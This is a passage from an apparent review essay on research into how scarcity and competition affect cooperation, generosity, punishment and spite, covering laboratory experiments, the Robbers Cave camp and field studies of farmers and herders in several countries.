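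The third experiment dealt with what the group approves of rather than what it does. Students received bonus points for contributing, and the other players supposedly set the size of the bonus. A contribution of 7 or 8 yuan earned a bonus worth 1 yuan in the strongly prosocial condition and 0.1 yuan in the weak condition. Scarcity again increased contributions only in the strong condition (5.71 yuan compared with 4.33). But because the bonus was worth money, students in a scarcity mindset may have cared more about the bonus than about the group's approval.

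There are other reasons for caution. The three experiments had only 60, 54 and 70 participants, most of them women. In the cooperative conditions, the standardised differences between the scarcity and abundance groups were about 0.8, 1.4 and 0.9, which are very large for such a mild manipulation. In the first two experiments, the scarcity group also felt more stressed and less confident, so stress may have contributed to the effect. The statistics published to show that the third experiment induced scarcity are the same as those for the second, even though the sample was larger. This may be only a copying error, but it means readers can't tell how well the third experiment's manipulation worked.

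### Short of time

Lack of time seems to have a different effect. In *Distinct benefit frames generate divergent effects of time scarcity mindset on prosocial behavior*, Yang (2025) surveyed 282 Chinese adults. Those who felt more rushed were less willing to help when helping brought them no benefit (a correlation of −0.20), but more willing when it did (0.16).

In the next experiment, half of the 299 participants imagined being overwhelmed with tasks at work and at home, and half imagined having plenty of time. They then divided an endowment between themselves and a fund for poor families. When donating brought no personal benefit, those who imagined being overwhelmed gave 41 per cent of the endowment and the others gave 63 per cent. When donating also benefited the donor, both groups gave about 65 per cent.

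This looks like what Roux, Goldsmith and Bonezzi predicted, but the second condition barely tested helping, because participants who donated more received a larger payment as well as imagined benefits such as networking. Someone interested only in money would have donated everything. People still kept about a third, which suggests that many didn't follow the incentives closely, perhaps because the whole bonus was worth no more than ten US cents. The participants also weren't short of time themselves. They agreed strongly that the person in the story was rushed, but this shows only that they understood the story.

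Luo and colleagues suggest that results differ because some studies ask people to give what they lack, while others, like their own, ask for something people have enough of. Yang's experiment does not fit this explanation, because participants who imagined being short of time gave less money, even though donating took almost no time. The results may instead differ because a contribution to a public good partly returns to the giver, while a donation to a stranger does not. Researchers could test both explanations by making people short of either time or money, then having them give either time or money, with and without a return.

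### When other opportunities are poor

In all these experiments, the researchers tried to make people lack something or feel that they did. Patricia Lockwood's group at the University of Birmingham instead changed the opportunities people came across. Vogel, Priestley and colleagues (2026) based the design of *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* on research into how animals choose prey. A bird that often meets fat worms should ignore thin ones, because eating a thin worm takes time it could spend catching a better one. The value of the best alternative given up is called the opportunity cost. Where fat worms are rare, this cost is lower, so the bird should eat thin worms too.

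Participants watched a nature documentary while offers appeared every few seconds. Each had a reward of 5, 10 or 20 credits and a stated chance of paying out. To accept one, they had to press a button rapidly or squeeze a handgrip, missing part of the film as they did so. In some blocks the credits went to them, and in others to an anonymous stranger who would never know who had earned them. Good offers were common in "rich" blocks and uncommon in "poor" ones, though both contained offers of every kind.

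Two online studies, with 237 and 219 participants, and a laboratory study with 54 gave similar results. People were more likely to accept an offer in a poor block than an equally valuable one in a rich block. The odds of acceptance in rich blocks were half those in poor blocks in the first study, and about a quarter to a third in the other two. This difference was larger when people worked for the stranger, especially for the more valuable offers, though people still favoured themselves overall.

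Vogel and colleagues compared 128 mathematical models of these choices. In the simplest kind, the value of an offer is

value = reward × probability − *o*

where *o* is the opportunity cost. In an invented example, a 60 per cent chance of 10 credits is worth 6 credits before costs. With an *o* of 4, typical of a poor block, the offer is worth 2 and the participant will probably accept. With an *o* of 7, typical of a rich block, it is worth −1 and he will probably go on watching the film. The best model had a separate *o* for each combination of recipient and environment, and also allowed for large rewards being less attractive than their size implies. The fitted costs were lower in poor blocks, and the gap between poor and rich was wider when people worked for the stranger. People who scored higher on empathy and emotional motivation had slightly lower costs for helping, with correlations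 of only about −0.1.

In the poor blocks, participants got worse offers, but they didn't start with less money or go hungry. Helping still took the same effort and meant missing as much of a film. The result therefore doesn't show that poverty makes people kinder. Real hardship usually combines a lack of goods with a lack of good opportunities, and these can affect helping in opposite ways. A taxi driver on a quiet night has less money, so giving €20 to a stranded stranger hurts more. But she also has few fares to lose, so she gives up less by driving him home for free. She might seem less generous than usual in a study that measured only cash gifts, but more generous in one that measured lifts.

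Helping more often in poor blocks did not leave the stranger better off. Participants earned more credits in rich blocks, both for themselves and for the stranger, although the difference was smaller for the stranger. They were choosier about when to help in rich blocks, but the better offers more than made up for this.

The evidence is stronger than for most of the scarcity experiments. Vogel and colleagues preregistered the two online studies, and the main result appeared in all three studies. But they excluded people who accepted more than 90 per cent of offers, a rule they had not preregistered for the first study. This removed 54 people, perhaps including some of the most helpful.

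The opportunity-cost interpretation is less certain. Every block contained 36 offers whatever the participant accepted, so taking a poor offer did not mean missing a better one. Participants may have saved their energy for better offers, but they may also have judged each offer against the others in the block, so that 10 credits seemed generous when other offers were 5 credits but small when they were 20. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could compare blocks in which accepting an offer makes the participant miss the next one with blocks in which it doesn't. Vogel and colleagues also suggest giving participants different sums of money beforehand, which would let researchers vary wealth and opportunities independently.

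## Experiments on competition

Participants in most scarcity experiments had no rivals. Competition could change both how people feel about one another and how they behave, but experimenters have usually measured only one.

### Counter-empathy

Lanzetta and Englis (1989) led participants to expect either to cooperate or to compete with another person, then recorded how they responded to that person's pleasure and pain. Participants who expected to cooperate shared the other person's feelings. Those who expected to compete tended to feel distress at the other person's pleasure and something closer to pleasure at their pain. Psychologists call these reversed reactions counter-empathic. They use the German word *Schadenfreude* for pleasure at someone's misfortune and *Glückschmerz* for displeasure at someone's good fortune.

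The participants were only expecting a contest, so any pleasure they took in a rival's pain was not revenge for a defeat. But they may have been pleased just because pain could make the rival easier to beat. To find out whether competition changes feelings more generally, researchers need to use events that can't affect who wins.

In *Their pain gives us pleasure*, Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014) assigned American adults to one of two invented online teams and told them that their team had completed 82 problem-solving tasks and the other team 84. In the competitive condition, only the first team to reach 100 would win a bonus. In the cooperative condition, everyone would win a bonus once the two teams had completed a combined 200 tasks. In the independent condition, each team would win its own bonus when it reached 100.

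Participants then read about small events that happened to members of both teams. For example, Brandon got soaked when a taxi drove through a puddle, and Liane ate a really good sandwich. After each event, participants rated how bad and how good it made them feel, on separate scales from 0 to 1. The table gives the standardised difference between their reactions to teammates and to members of the other team.

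| Reaction | Competing teams | Independent teams | Cooperating teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling bad about a misfortune (stronger for teammates) | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Feeling good about good fortune (stronger for teammates) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| *Schadenfreude* (stronger for the other team) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| *Glückschmerz* (stronger for the other team) | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

These figures compare each participant's own ratings of the two teams, so they can't be compared directly with the differences between groups in the stress experiments. The table shows that belonging to separate teams was enough to produce some bias, competition roughly doubled most of it, and cooperation nearly removed it.

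Even in the competitive condition, participants on average still felt more bad than good about a rival's misfortune.

The exclusions may have exaggerated the effect of competition. Cikara and colleagues analysed 202 of the 320 participants. They dropped 74 for misidentifying how the two teams were related. Only two of the 74 were in the competitive condition, and almost all the others believed that cooperating or independent teams were competing. People who assume that two teams must be rivals may be more competitive by temperament, and the exclusions removed them from the cooperative and independent conditions but not from the competitive one. Their mistake also suggests that people readily see competition where there is none.

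Competition seems to have reduced affective empathy but not cognitive empathy. When Cikara and colleagues asked another 57 people in the competitive condition how each event made the person in the story feel, their answers showed no bias against the rival team. Zaki argues in *Empathy* that people are often motivated to avoid empathy, for example because it interferes with competition. A boxer who shared his opponent's pain would find it hard to keep punching, but he still needs to know when his opponent is hurt.

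### What keeps the bias going

People may react differently to teammates and rivals because they feel extra warmth towards teammates or because they feel hostility towards rivals. To separate the two explanations, Cikara and colleagues also measured reactions to people who belonged to neither team. The reactions of 48 participants in the competitive condition suggested hostility towards rivals rather than unusual empathy for teammates.

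In later experiments, the researchers told participants that their own team had pulled ahead or had already won. The bias remained in both cases. This is hard to explain with the stake theory, because a beaten rival can no longer deprive anyone of the bonus, and a rival's wet clothes never affected the bonus anyway. People's feelings seem to depend on who they think their rivals are, as well as on what they currently stand to gain or lose. The bias did shrink when the researchers used a picture of a social network to make the two teams look less like unified groups.

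Richins, Barreto and colleagues (2018) report in *Empathic Responses Are Reduced to Competitive but Not Non-Competitive Outgroups* that people showed less empathy toward outside groups only when those groups were competitors.

Feelings about rivals also predict behaviour to some extent. Cikara and colleagues cite research on sports fans in which those whose reward-related brain regions responded more strongly to rivals' suffering were less willing to relieve a rival fan's pain. This is only a correlation, since fans who already hated the other side would show both. In *Facing Enemies*, Mitschke found a less straightforward relationship in a competitive game where players could punish each other. Players reacted positively to an opponent's expression of pain, but then punished that opponent less. They felt distress at the pain only if the opponent had not provoked them. So someone may enjoy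 a rival's pain and still treat the rival more gently afterwards, perhaps because they feel the rival has suffered enough.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Economists have argued for centuries about whether competition makes people behave worse. Adam Smith thought that markets had a civilising influence, while Karl Marx expected them to bring out the worst in people. In an experiment by Falk and Szech, participants were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Other researchers later used different designs and questioned how robust the finding was and what it meant.

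Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, suspected that such disagreements came partly from differences in experimental design. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each experiment had to include one competitive condition and one control condition, use real money and avoid deceiving participants. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. In January 2022, the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

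The teams interpreted the question in very different ways. Twenty-three measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four measured something else. Three of the designs illustrate the range:

- Participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed. In the competitive condition, anyone who claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent got an extra 70 pence. The measure was how far people exaggerated.
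- Participants positioned sliders on a screen. In the competitive condition, the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then divided 50 pence between themselves and a charity.
- Groups of four turned words into numbers. In the competitive condition, they received symbolic medals according to their rank. They could then pay a small amount to increase or reduce one another's money.

In the puzzle design, competition makes lying more profitable, so people may lie more without becoming less honest in general. The other two designs test whether competition affects a later decision that can't change who wins.

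### The average and the spread

Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The standardised difference was −0.086 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027) when Huber and colleagues analysed every experiment in the same way, and −0.085 when they used each team's own planned analysis. Both estimates are less than half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. They are close to the −0.06 that Nitschke and colleagues found for acute stress, but more trustworthy, because Huber and colleagues registered all 45 experiments in advance and reported every result.

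When the designs were analysed the same way, competition made behaviour significantly worse in seven and significantly better in two, at the 5 per cent level. Because each experiment had a limited number of participants, chance alone would give a typical design an error of about 0.108. The results varied much more than that, and Huber and colleagues estimated that about 73 per cent of the variation came from real differences between the designs.

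They measured these differences with τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects. A design's true effect is the result it would give with unlimited participants. They estimated τ at 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 per cent of such designs and worsen it by at least 0.2 in about 25 per cent.

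This means that one experiment reveals little about competition in general. The uncertainty from a typical single design combines both sources of variation:

√(0.108² + 0.169²) ≈ 0.20

A researcher who ran one randomly chosen design could therefore expect a result anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.31. Recruiting more people removes only the first source, so even with unlimited participants the range would be from −0.415 to 0.246. The researcher would then have a very precise estimate of competition's effect in one game, but could still be wrong about whether competition usually does harm.

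The spread also makes the average hard to apply. The average depends on which designs the teams submitted, and it might have been different if fewer designs had measured cheating and more had measured charity. Someone who wants to predict how competition will affect a sales team or a school needs to know which features of a competition do harm.

Huber and colleagues could not identify those features. They classified the designs by the behaviour measured, by whether winning paid money, and by whether the moral choice affected the chance of winning. Together, these three differences explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation between designs. With 45 designs, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate influence, and the researchers recommend varying one feature at a time. The teams' ratings of the quality of each other's designs did not predict the size of the effect either.

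Dropout may also account for part of the average effect. Four designs had different dropout rates in the competitive and control conditions, and these designs tended to find larger harmful effects. The estimate for the remaining 41 designs was −0.066. All the participants competed online with strangers, usually for small sums, so the result may not apply to colleagues who want the same promotion.

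### Losing

Isler's team ran one of the 45 experiments, which he describes in *Does competition make us less moral?* (2023). Two people competed in a number-guessing game, and then each played a separate game that measured honesty. Competition had an overall effect of about −0.1, which was not statistically significant. When the team looked at winners and losers separately, only the losers had become more dishonest (−0.34).

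If this is right, competition may do harm mainly by leaving some people worse off than others. That would fit Gino and Pierce's earlier finding that people cheated more when they received less money than their partners. But Isler's team had not planned the comparison, and nobody had repeated it when he described it. Losers may also have differed from winners before the game if guessing well took any skill. Researchers could test the idea by choosing winners at random, so that losing is the only difference between the two groups.

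### Competing within or between groups

West and colleagues (2006) had participants play a prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes. In this game, as in the public goods game, self-interest conflicts with the common good. The researchers varied whether people competed mainly with members of their own group or also with people in other groups, and kept the rest of the game the same.

People cooperated less when their rivals were mostly in their own group, as the theory of the scale of competition predicts. This is good evidence that people respond to who their rivals are, but it doesn't show that they care less about those rivals. Even a player who wants only the prize has reason to cooperate more when the main rivals are in other groups.

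Competition between groups may make people help their own group more. *The evolutionary benefits of cooperation*, West's popular account of this research, describes experiments in which giving people red or blue T-shirts made them cooperate more readily with those in the same colour. West warns that leaders can exploit this tendency by playing up an outside enemy.

### The Robbers Cave camp

The most famous study of competition between groups took place at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team recruited healthy, well-adjusted boys of about 11 who had never met. They chose boys from similar families so that differences in background could not account for any hostility (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*).

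The boys first formed two separate groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers. The staff then brought them together for a tournament in which, as Sherif and colleagues put it, "the victory of one group meant loss for the other". The boys insulted each other, fought and raided each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag. Meanwhile, each group became more united.

Simply bringing the two groups together afterwards did not help. They watched films in the same hall and ate in the same room, and two of the meals ended with the boys throwing food at each other. At one joint session, a Rattler noticed that the pencils were "Eagle" brand and dropped his, and most of the other Rattlers did the same.

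The staff then created a water shortage. They closed the valve on the camp's water tank, put two boulders on top of it and stuffed the tap with sacking. Both groups grew thirsty, and as far as they could tell, neither could fix the problem alone. Later, they had to pool their resources to get a film they wanted, and work together on the only vehicle that could fetch food when everyone was hungry. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that a series of such tasks gradually reduced the hostility and that boys began to choose friends from the other group. His term "superordinate goals" means goals that both groups strongly want but can reach only together.

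### What the archives revealed

The psychologist Gina Perry later studied Sherif's records and interviewed former campers and staff. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes much more interference by staff than the usual story includes. Staff adjusted the scores to keep the tournament close. O. J. Harvey, Sherif's assistant, told her that they let the Eagles win because some boys were already homesick and the group might have fallen apart after a defeat. Harvey had also picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. The adults ignored bad behaviour that an ordinary camp would have stopped, until two cooks threatened to quit over the swearing and food throwing.

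An earlier camp, in 1953, had failed. The boys there began as a single group, and those who had made friends resented being split up. Staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. According to Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018), a blog post about Perry's book, the boys helped put it back up and suspected the staff. Sherif's summary lists the 1953 camp among his three experiments but bases its conclusions on the other two.

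Perry's evidence also has limits. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) acknowledges that the men she interviewed were not a representative sample and that many of their memories were hazy after 60 years. She also added some dialogue and imagined some of the boys' thoughts for her book. But her most damaging evidence about the 1954 tournament comes from Harvey, who helped to run it and had little reason to lie.

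Robbers Cave shows that ordinary boys can become hostile when they compete for prizes under adults who tolerate and sometimes encourage hostility, but it doesn't show that competition alone is enough. The 1953 camp suggests that existing friendships can prevent hostility, although those boys also had good reason to suspect that the adults were manipulating them.

The evidence for shared goals is also weaker than it looks, because no comparison group spent the last days of camp without them. The boys may have been tired of fighting, and Perry reports that they were relieved when the conflict ended. The adults had also stopped setting them against each other. Cikara's experiment, which randomly assigned people to competing or cooperating teams, is better evidence that a shared goal reduces bias, but its teams had no history of conflict.

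### Scarcity and racial discrimination

Outside a summer camp, groups often have a history with each other before a shortage begins. Krosch (2019) notes that during the 2008 recession, American workers from minority groups were more likely than white workers to have their hours cut or be required to take unpaid leave. Employers' prejudice might explain part of this difference, as might the kinds of jobs people held.

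In *Economic scarcity alters the perception of race* (2014), Krosch and Amodio tested one way a shortage could increase discrimination. They first asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "When blacks make economic gains, whites lose out economically". The Dish's *Scarcity Breeds Racism* (2014) reports that those who agreed more strongly saw mixed-race faces as "blacker". In the second study, participants who had seen words related to scarcity needed fewer Black features in a mixed-race face to classify it as Black.

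Krosch and Amodio then reconstructed how participants pictured a Black face. The image from the scarcity condition was darker and more stereotypical than the one from the control condition. In the last study, new participants saw the two images side by side and divided $15 between the people shown. According to Medical Xpress (2014), they gave significantly less to the face from the scarcity condition.

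The four studies suggest that scarcity changes how people see faces and that this change leads to discrimination, but they don't test both steps in the same people. The participants who divided the money had not been through the scarcity condition. The first study measured an existing belief, so prejudice may explain both why some people believed that Black people's gains were their own losses and why they saw the faces differently. The scarcity words are also a brief reminder, much like the methods that often failed in the 2021 audit.

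Civai and colleagues describe later experiments in which white Americans under scarcity showed a delayed electrical response to dark faces and less activity in a brain region for recognising faces. These differences went with sharing less with Black people. Further studies by Berkebile-Weinberg, Krosch and Amodio link scarcity to racial stereotyping. In PsyPost's *Economic scarcity can invigorate racial stereotypes and even alter our mental representations*, Berkebile says that the team had not yet tested what drives the effects. If scarcity has these effects because people see the other race as rivals for the same resources, it should cause less discrimination when people believe that both groups will gain or lose together.

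### Shortages that unite and shortages that divide

A shortage can make people cooperate or compete, depending on how they can end it. The water shortage at Robbers Cave affected both groups of boys, and restoring the supply for one group restored it for the other. If the staff had instead offered the last full barrel to the winner of a tug-of-war, the boys would have been just as thirsty, but each group would have gained from the other's defeat.

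Real shortages often give people reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Neighbours who depend on one canal all benefit from repairing it, but each also benefits from taking more than a fair share of the water. In a theoretical model that Civai and colleagues describe, water scarcity weakens cooperation among farmers especially when their land is unequal, because richer farmers have less to fear from penalties and poorer ones start to copy their selfish behaviour. Some real farmers, however, favour their own group less in lean seasons than after the harvest.

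The experiments support this distinction only indirectly. Cikara and colleagues varied whether teams were rivals, but neither team was short of anything it needed. Luo and colleagues made students short of tokens without making them rivals, and the students contributed more when most of their partners did. A direct test would vary both scarcity and rivalry. Two groups would both have plenty of tokens or both have too few to earn a reward, and they could gain extra tokens either by working together or at each other's expense. If scarcity is harmful mainly because it creates rivals, groups with too few tokens should treat each other worse than groups with plenty do, but only when one group's gain is the other's loss.

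## Helping in real shortages

Researchers can't impose real shortages on people, so they study those who already have too little, often with the same money games they use in the laboratory. These participants have real debts, are sometimes hungry, and may be playing for about a day's wage. However, the researchers can't randomly assign who faces a shortage, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other differences. For example, farmers are poorer before a harvest than after it, but they may also be sicker or have less work to do, and two districts with different pasture probably differ in other ways too.

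Testing the same people or villages in different seasons removes many of these differences, because farmers keep their religion, their neighbours and most of their habits from one season to the next.

### Afghan farmers in two seasons

Bartoš (2021), in *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, tested male farmers from ten villages in Balkh, one of the poorest provinces of Afghanistan. Bartoš tested 291 men in April 2013, before the main harvest, and 207 of them again in October, after the harvest. Most of the others had left to find work. April was the harder month. About 86 per cent of the men were in debt then, compared with 70 per cent in October, and illness or injury had kept them from working for about eight of the previous 30 days, compared with two in October.

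The men played a dictator game with 10 units, worth about $2, and a second version with a third man as an observer. The observer had 5 units and could pay 1 to take 3 away from the dictator, or 2 to take away 6. He decided in advance how to respond to every possible gift, so Bartoš could work out the smallest gift each observer would leave unpunished. All the players came from the same village but never learned who their partners were.

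The men shared about as much in both seasons. In the plain dictator game, they gave 3.03 units before the harvest and 3.22 after it, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Bartoš calculates that the design could detect a change of about 12 per cent, so a large drop in giving is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Punishment fell sharply, however. The smallest gift that observers left unpunished averaged 3.03 units after the harvest but only 1.35 before it, a gap of about one standard deviation. After the harvest, 94 per cent would have punished a man who gave nothing, compared with 62 per cent before it. (These figures leave out the 13 per cent of responses that followed no clear pattern.)

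Bartoš found that the change in punishment was no different among men who were better off in the lean season than among the majority, who were worse off. This suggests that observers weren't simply trying to keep their money. The change was larger in villages that had lost more wealth. Bartoš concludes that village norms become more lenient in hard times, which protects families who can't afford to share. This is plausible, though the comparison covers only ten villages.

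Both results could also arise because money matters more in a shortage, although Bartoš considers this unlikely. When everyone is short, giving hurts the giver more but also helps the recipient more, and these effects roughly cancel out, as the stake theory predicts. A fine also does more harm to the man who loses the money, but it helps nobody. Men who cared about their neighbours would then have good reason to keep sharing but punish less, especially in the villages that suffered most.

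Prolonged leniency could do harm, because cooperation in laboratory experiments tends to break down when players cannot punish those who hold back. But Bartoš also cites historical cases, collected by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in which communities facing shortages reduced their fines for breaking water-sharing rules and continued to cooperate.

### Neighbours and outsiders

Boonmanunt and Meier (2023), in *The Effect of Financial Constraints on In-Group Bias*, came closer to a randomised experiment. They randomly assigned 24 villages in north-eastern Thailand to sessions before the rice harvest and another 24 to sessions after it, with 568 farmers in all. Average monthly household income was about 11,500 baht before the harvest and 42,400 after it.

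In each season, half the farmers played with people from their own village and half with people from another village. In one game, two players each had 40 baht and could keep it or pass it to the other, who would receive double. In another, observers could pay to reduce the players' earnings. After the harvest, farmers cooperated more with their own villagers than with outsiders, and they punished outsiders more. Before the harvest, when money was short, neither bias was significant. In a dictator game, though, farmers gave more to their own villagers in both seasons.

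Aksoy and Palma (2019), in *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, studied coffee farmers in an isolated Guatemalan village, whose income falls steeply outside the harvest months. The farmers favoured their own group when sharing and when cheating on someone else's behalf, but only during the harvest. According to The Swaddle's *Cheating to Make Money is Influenced By Your Personality, Not the Circumstances*, Palma believes scarcity made them more empathetic, so that they cared as much about outsiders as about friends and family.

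That explanation goes beyond what the games showed. A gap between insiders and outsiders can close because people treat outsiders better or insiders worse, and only the first would suggest more empathy. Even then, the reason might be the reciprocity that Civai and colleagues expect in close-knit villages. But the games were anonymous, so in that case the farmers would have been acting out of habit.

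Scarcity had no significant effect on how much the Guatemalan farmers cheated for their own benefit, Aksoy told AgriLife Today (*Cheater, cheater*, 2019). Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier found the same among the Thai farmers. In the studies that Elbæk and colleagues combined, by contrast, a lack of money increased cheating. One possible reason is that everyone in a farming village expects the lean season, whereas a laboratory participant who gets less than his partner may feel unfairly treated.

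A reminder of the social norm against cheating reduced cheating among the Thai farmers after the harvest but had no effect before it. Luo's students, by contrast, followed a cooperative norm more closely when they were short of tokens. The students knew how often other players actually contributed, and that knowledge may influence people under pressure more than a reminder of how they ought to behave.

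### Less trust before the harvest

*Does Scarcity Reduce Cooperation?* (Agneman, Falco and colleagues, 2020) reports a less encouraging result from central Tanzania, where many farmers run short of food as well as money. Before the harvest, seven in ten households said they had gone without enough food at some point in the past month, compared with three in ten afterwards.

The team had 363 farmers play a trust game framed as farming. Each farmer received 4,000 shillings, roughly a day's minimum wage for farm work, and could invest all, half or none of it in seeds for a joint project with an anonymous partner. The project's harvest was worth three times the investment, and the partner decided how to divide it. Farmers invested significantly less before the real harvest than after it, and the difference was larger among the poorer ones. Farmers who took part in both seasons showed the same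 change.

Hungry farmers may have invested less without caring any less about their partners. Investing paid off on average, so even a selfish farmer had a reason to do it, but a farmer with little food at home would suffer more if the partner kept everything. Agneman and colleagues predicted the drop in investment for this reason. If they are right, hunger should reduce risky investments but not simple gifts. The Afghan farmers' steady giving fits this prediction, although Bartoš did not measure food shortage in the same way.

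### Spite on poor pasture

Some people face scarcity even after the harvest. *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) compared herders in two parts of southern Namibia. One area produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth per hectare, and the other less than 100. The difference comes from the soil, not from careless herding. All 120 herders belonged to the same ethnic group, and the two areas had similarly low population densities.

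Each herder received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a local day's wage, and could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of an anonymous partner's dollars. Doing so made no one richer and could only put the herder ahead of the partner, with 9 dollars to 5 if the partner did nothing. In the area with poor pasture, 40 per cent of herders destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23 per cent in the better area, a standardised difference of roughly 0.4.

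An earlier version of the study, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), reports that a quarter of the herders expected their partner to destroy their money, and most of those destroyed their partner's money. But this expectation doesn't fully explain the difference between the areas. Among herders who expected no harm, 22 per cent in the poor area still destroyed money, compared with 7 per cent in the better one.

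The same herders also played a public goods game. They contributed 47 per cent of their money in the poor area and about 45 per cent in the better one, not a significant difference. Herders who had destroyed their partner's money tended to contribute slightly more than the rest, which suggests they were not generally hostile. Prediger and colleagues suggest that herders cooperate when everyone can gain and act spitefully when the only thing at stake is who ends up ahead.

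The evidence that poor pasture causes spite is modest. The researchers report p = 0.04 for the difference in destruction, but they used a one-sided test, which can detect only more destruction in the poor area. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The difference remained when they controlled for herd size and for what herders expected of their partners. Selective migration is also unlikely to explain the difference, because newcomers need permission to settle. But with only two areas, some other lasting difference between them could be responsible.

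### Which kinds of behaviour changed

Some of the disagreement disappears when we sort the results by behaviour.

| Behaviour | When people had less |
|---|---|
| Giving in a dictator game | About the same (Afghanistan, Thailand) |
| Contributing to a public good | About the same (Namibia) |
| Cheating for oneself | About the same (Thailand, Guatemala) |
| Trusting a partner with money | Less (Tanzania) |
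| Paying to punish unfair sharing | Less (Afghanistan) |
| Favouring one's own group | Less in some tasks (Thailand, Guatemala) |
| Paying to destroy a partner's money | More (Namibia) |

Simple giving hardly changed between seasons in Afghanistan and Thailand. Bartoš cites the Guatemalan study as further evidence that sharing is stable, although the farmers there favoured their own group only during the harvest. The clearest changes were in how much people trusted a partner and whether they would pay to hurt someone. Scarcity seems to have had opposite effects on punishment and destruction, but the Afghan observers were judging how a man treated somebody else, while the Namibian herders were comparing themselves with a partner.

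The explanation based on close-knit villages fits the Afghan, Thai and Guatemalan results, but not the Namibian one, because the Namibian herders also lived in small settlements among people with the same culture and the same problems. Rivalry may matter more than close ties. An Afghan farmer who owns his land loses little when a neighbour's wheat does well. Namibian herders share their pasture, so one man's goats leave less grass for another's, and this is a greater threat where grass is sparse.

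The Namibian shortage is also permanent, while the others were seasonal. Researchers could check whether this matters by testing the herders again after good rains. If herders in the poor area destroyed less money than before, immediate shortage would be a likely cause of their earlier behavior. If they destroyed just as much, the cause would more likely be long experience of scarcity or some other difference between the areas.

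### Famine

None of these communities was starving. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of Uganda during a severe famine in the 1960s. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he described people who had stopped helping even their own relatives and portrayed selfishness as part of their culture. Prediger and colleagues cite his account as an example of what can happen when people no longer have enough to survive.

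Townsend and colleagues (2020) tested this description of the Ik in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*. In dictator games, the Ik gave about as much as people elsewhere. Their culture also encourages sharing with those in need and includes a belief in supernatural punishment for selfishness. The Ik gave more when the researchers referred to these ideas in the game.

This is good evidence against a lasting culture of selfishness, but it doesn't show that Turnbull misreported the famine, because games played decades later can't measure how much the Ik shared when they were starving. Townsend and colleagues accept that he may have seen people behave selfishly, and argue that the Ik began cooperating again once they had enough to share.

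Studies of other famines suggest that sharing changes as hunger deepens. In a 1980 review, the anthropologist Robert Dirks described three stages. When food first runs short, people often become more sociable and share more widely. As the shortage continues, they save their energy and share with fewer people, until they help almost no one outside their close family. In the final stage, even family members may stop sharing food with each other. The evidence for these stages is mostly observers' accounts rather than measurements, and some famines may not follow them. But the stages could explain why witnesses who arrive at different times in the same famine disagree about how much people share.

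The later stages fit the survival threshold in the risk-pooling simulation, below which a herder stops giving. Bartoš notes that in an extreme disaster, even equal shares could leave everyone with too little to live on. A mother who refuses to give a neighbour food at that point may still care about him as much as before.

Extreme scarcity can also lead people to harm those they would normally support. Prediger and colleagues describe research by Miguel (2005) in rural Tanzania, where murders of elderly women accused of witchcraft increased after floods and droughts. The victims came from poor households, and the killers were typically relatives. The women were less productive than others in the household, so their deaths left more food for the rest. These killings suggest that scarcity may not always narrow people's help to their family as a whole, since some families turn against their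 weakest members.

### Cyclones and lockdowns

A sudden disaster can leave people with less and surround them with others in need. Vardy and Atkinson (2019) studied people in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, after a severe cyclone. People behaved less generously if they had suffered more property damage, but more generously if they had encountered more people in distress.

This roughly fits what the stake theory predicts when the giver or the recipient is in need. But people's experiences of the cyclone were not randomly assigned. Poorer families may have had flimsier houses, and kind people may have gone out looking for neighbours in trouble. The result is still useful because it separates two things that most disaster studies combine as "exposure".

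The COVID-19 pandemic also threatened almost everyone at once. Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2022) analysed four years of charitable donations in the United States and a dictator game they ran over six months of the pandemic. People gave more in both when the virus threatened their county, but a more severe threat did not lead to more giving. A threat of illness is not the same as a shortage, and regular donors probably had money to spare. In their 2024 review, Civai and colleagues describe other research in which stress over pandemic shortages led some people to donate and others to hoard, depending on the person and the culture.

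Civai, Caserotti and colleagues (2022), in *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, asked 600 people in the United Kingdom in May 2020, and another 300 in August, what they felt short of. Participants imagined receiving £100 from their local council and decided how much to give back. The council would double the contributions and divide them among 50 residents, so each pound would return 4 pence to the giver. In a second scenario, participants imagined having ten eight-hour periods outdoors. For each one they gave up, the lockdown would end 16 hours sooner for everyone.

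People who had more trouble with income, bills or groceries were neither more nor less cooperative. As described earlier, missing company and missing freedom had opposite effects, but both were small. For each extra point on a five-point scale of missing company, people gave about £3 more and sacrificed about a quarter of an outdoor period more. For each extra point on the scale of missing freedom, they sacrificed about a quarter of a period less. Participants' belief in mutual help predicted how much money they gave about three times as well as missing company did.

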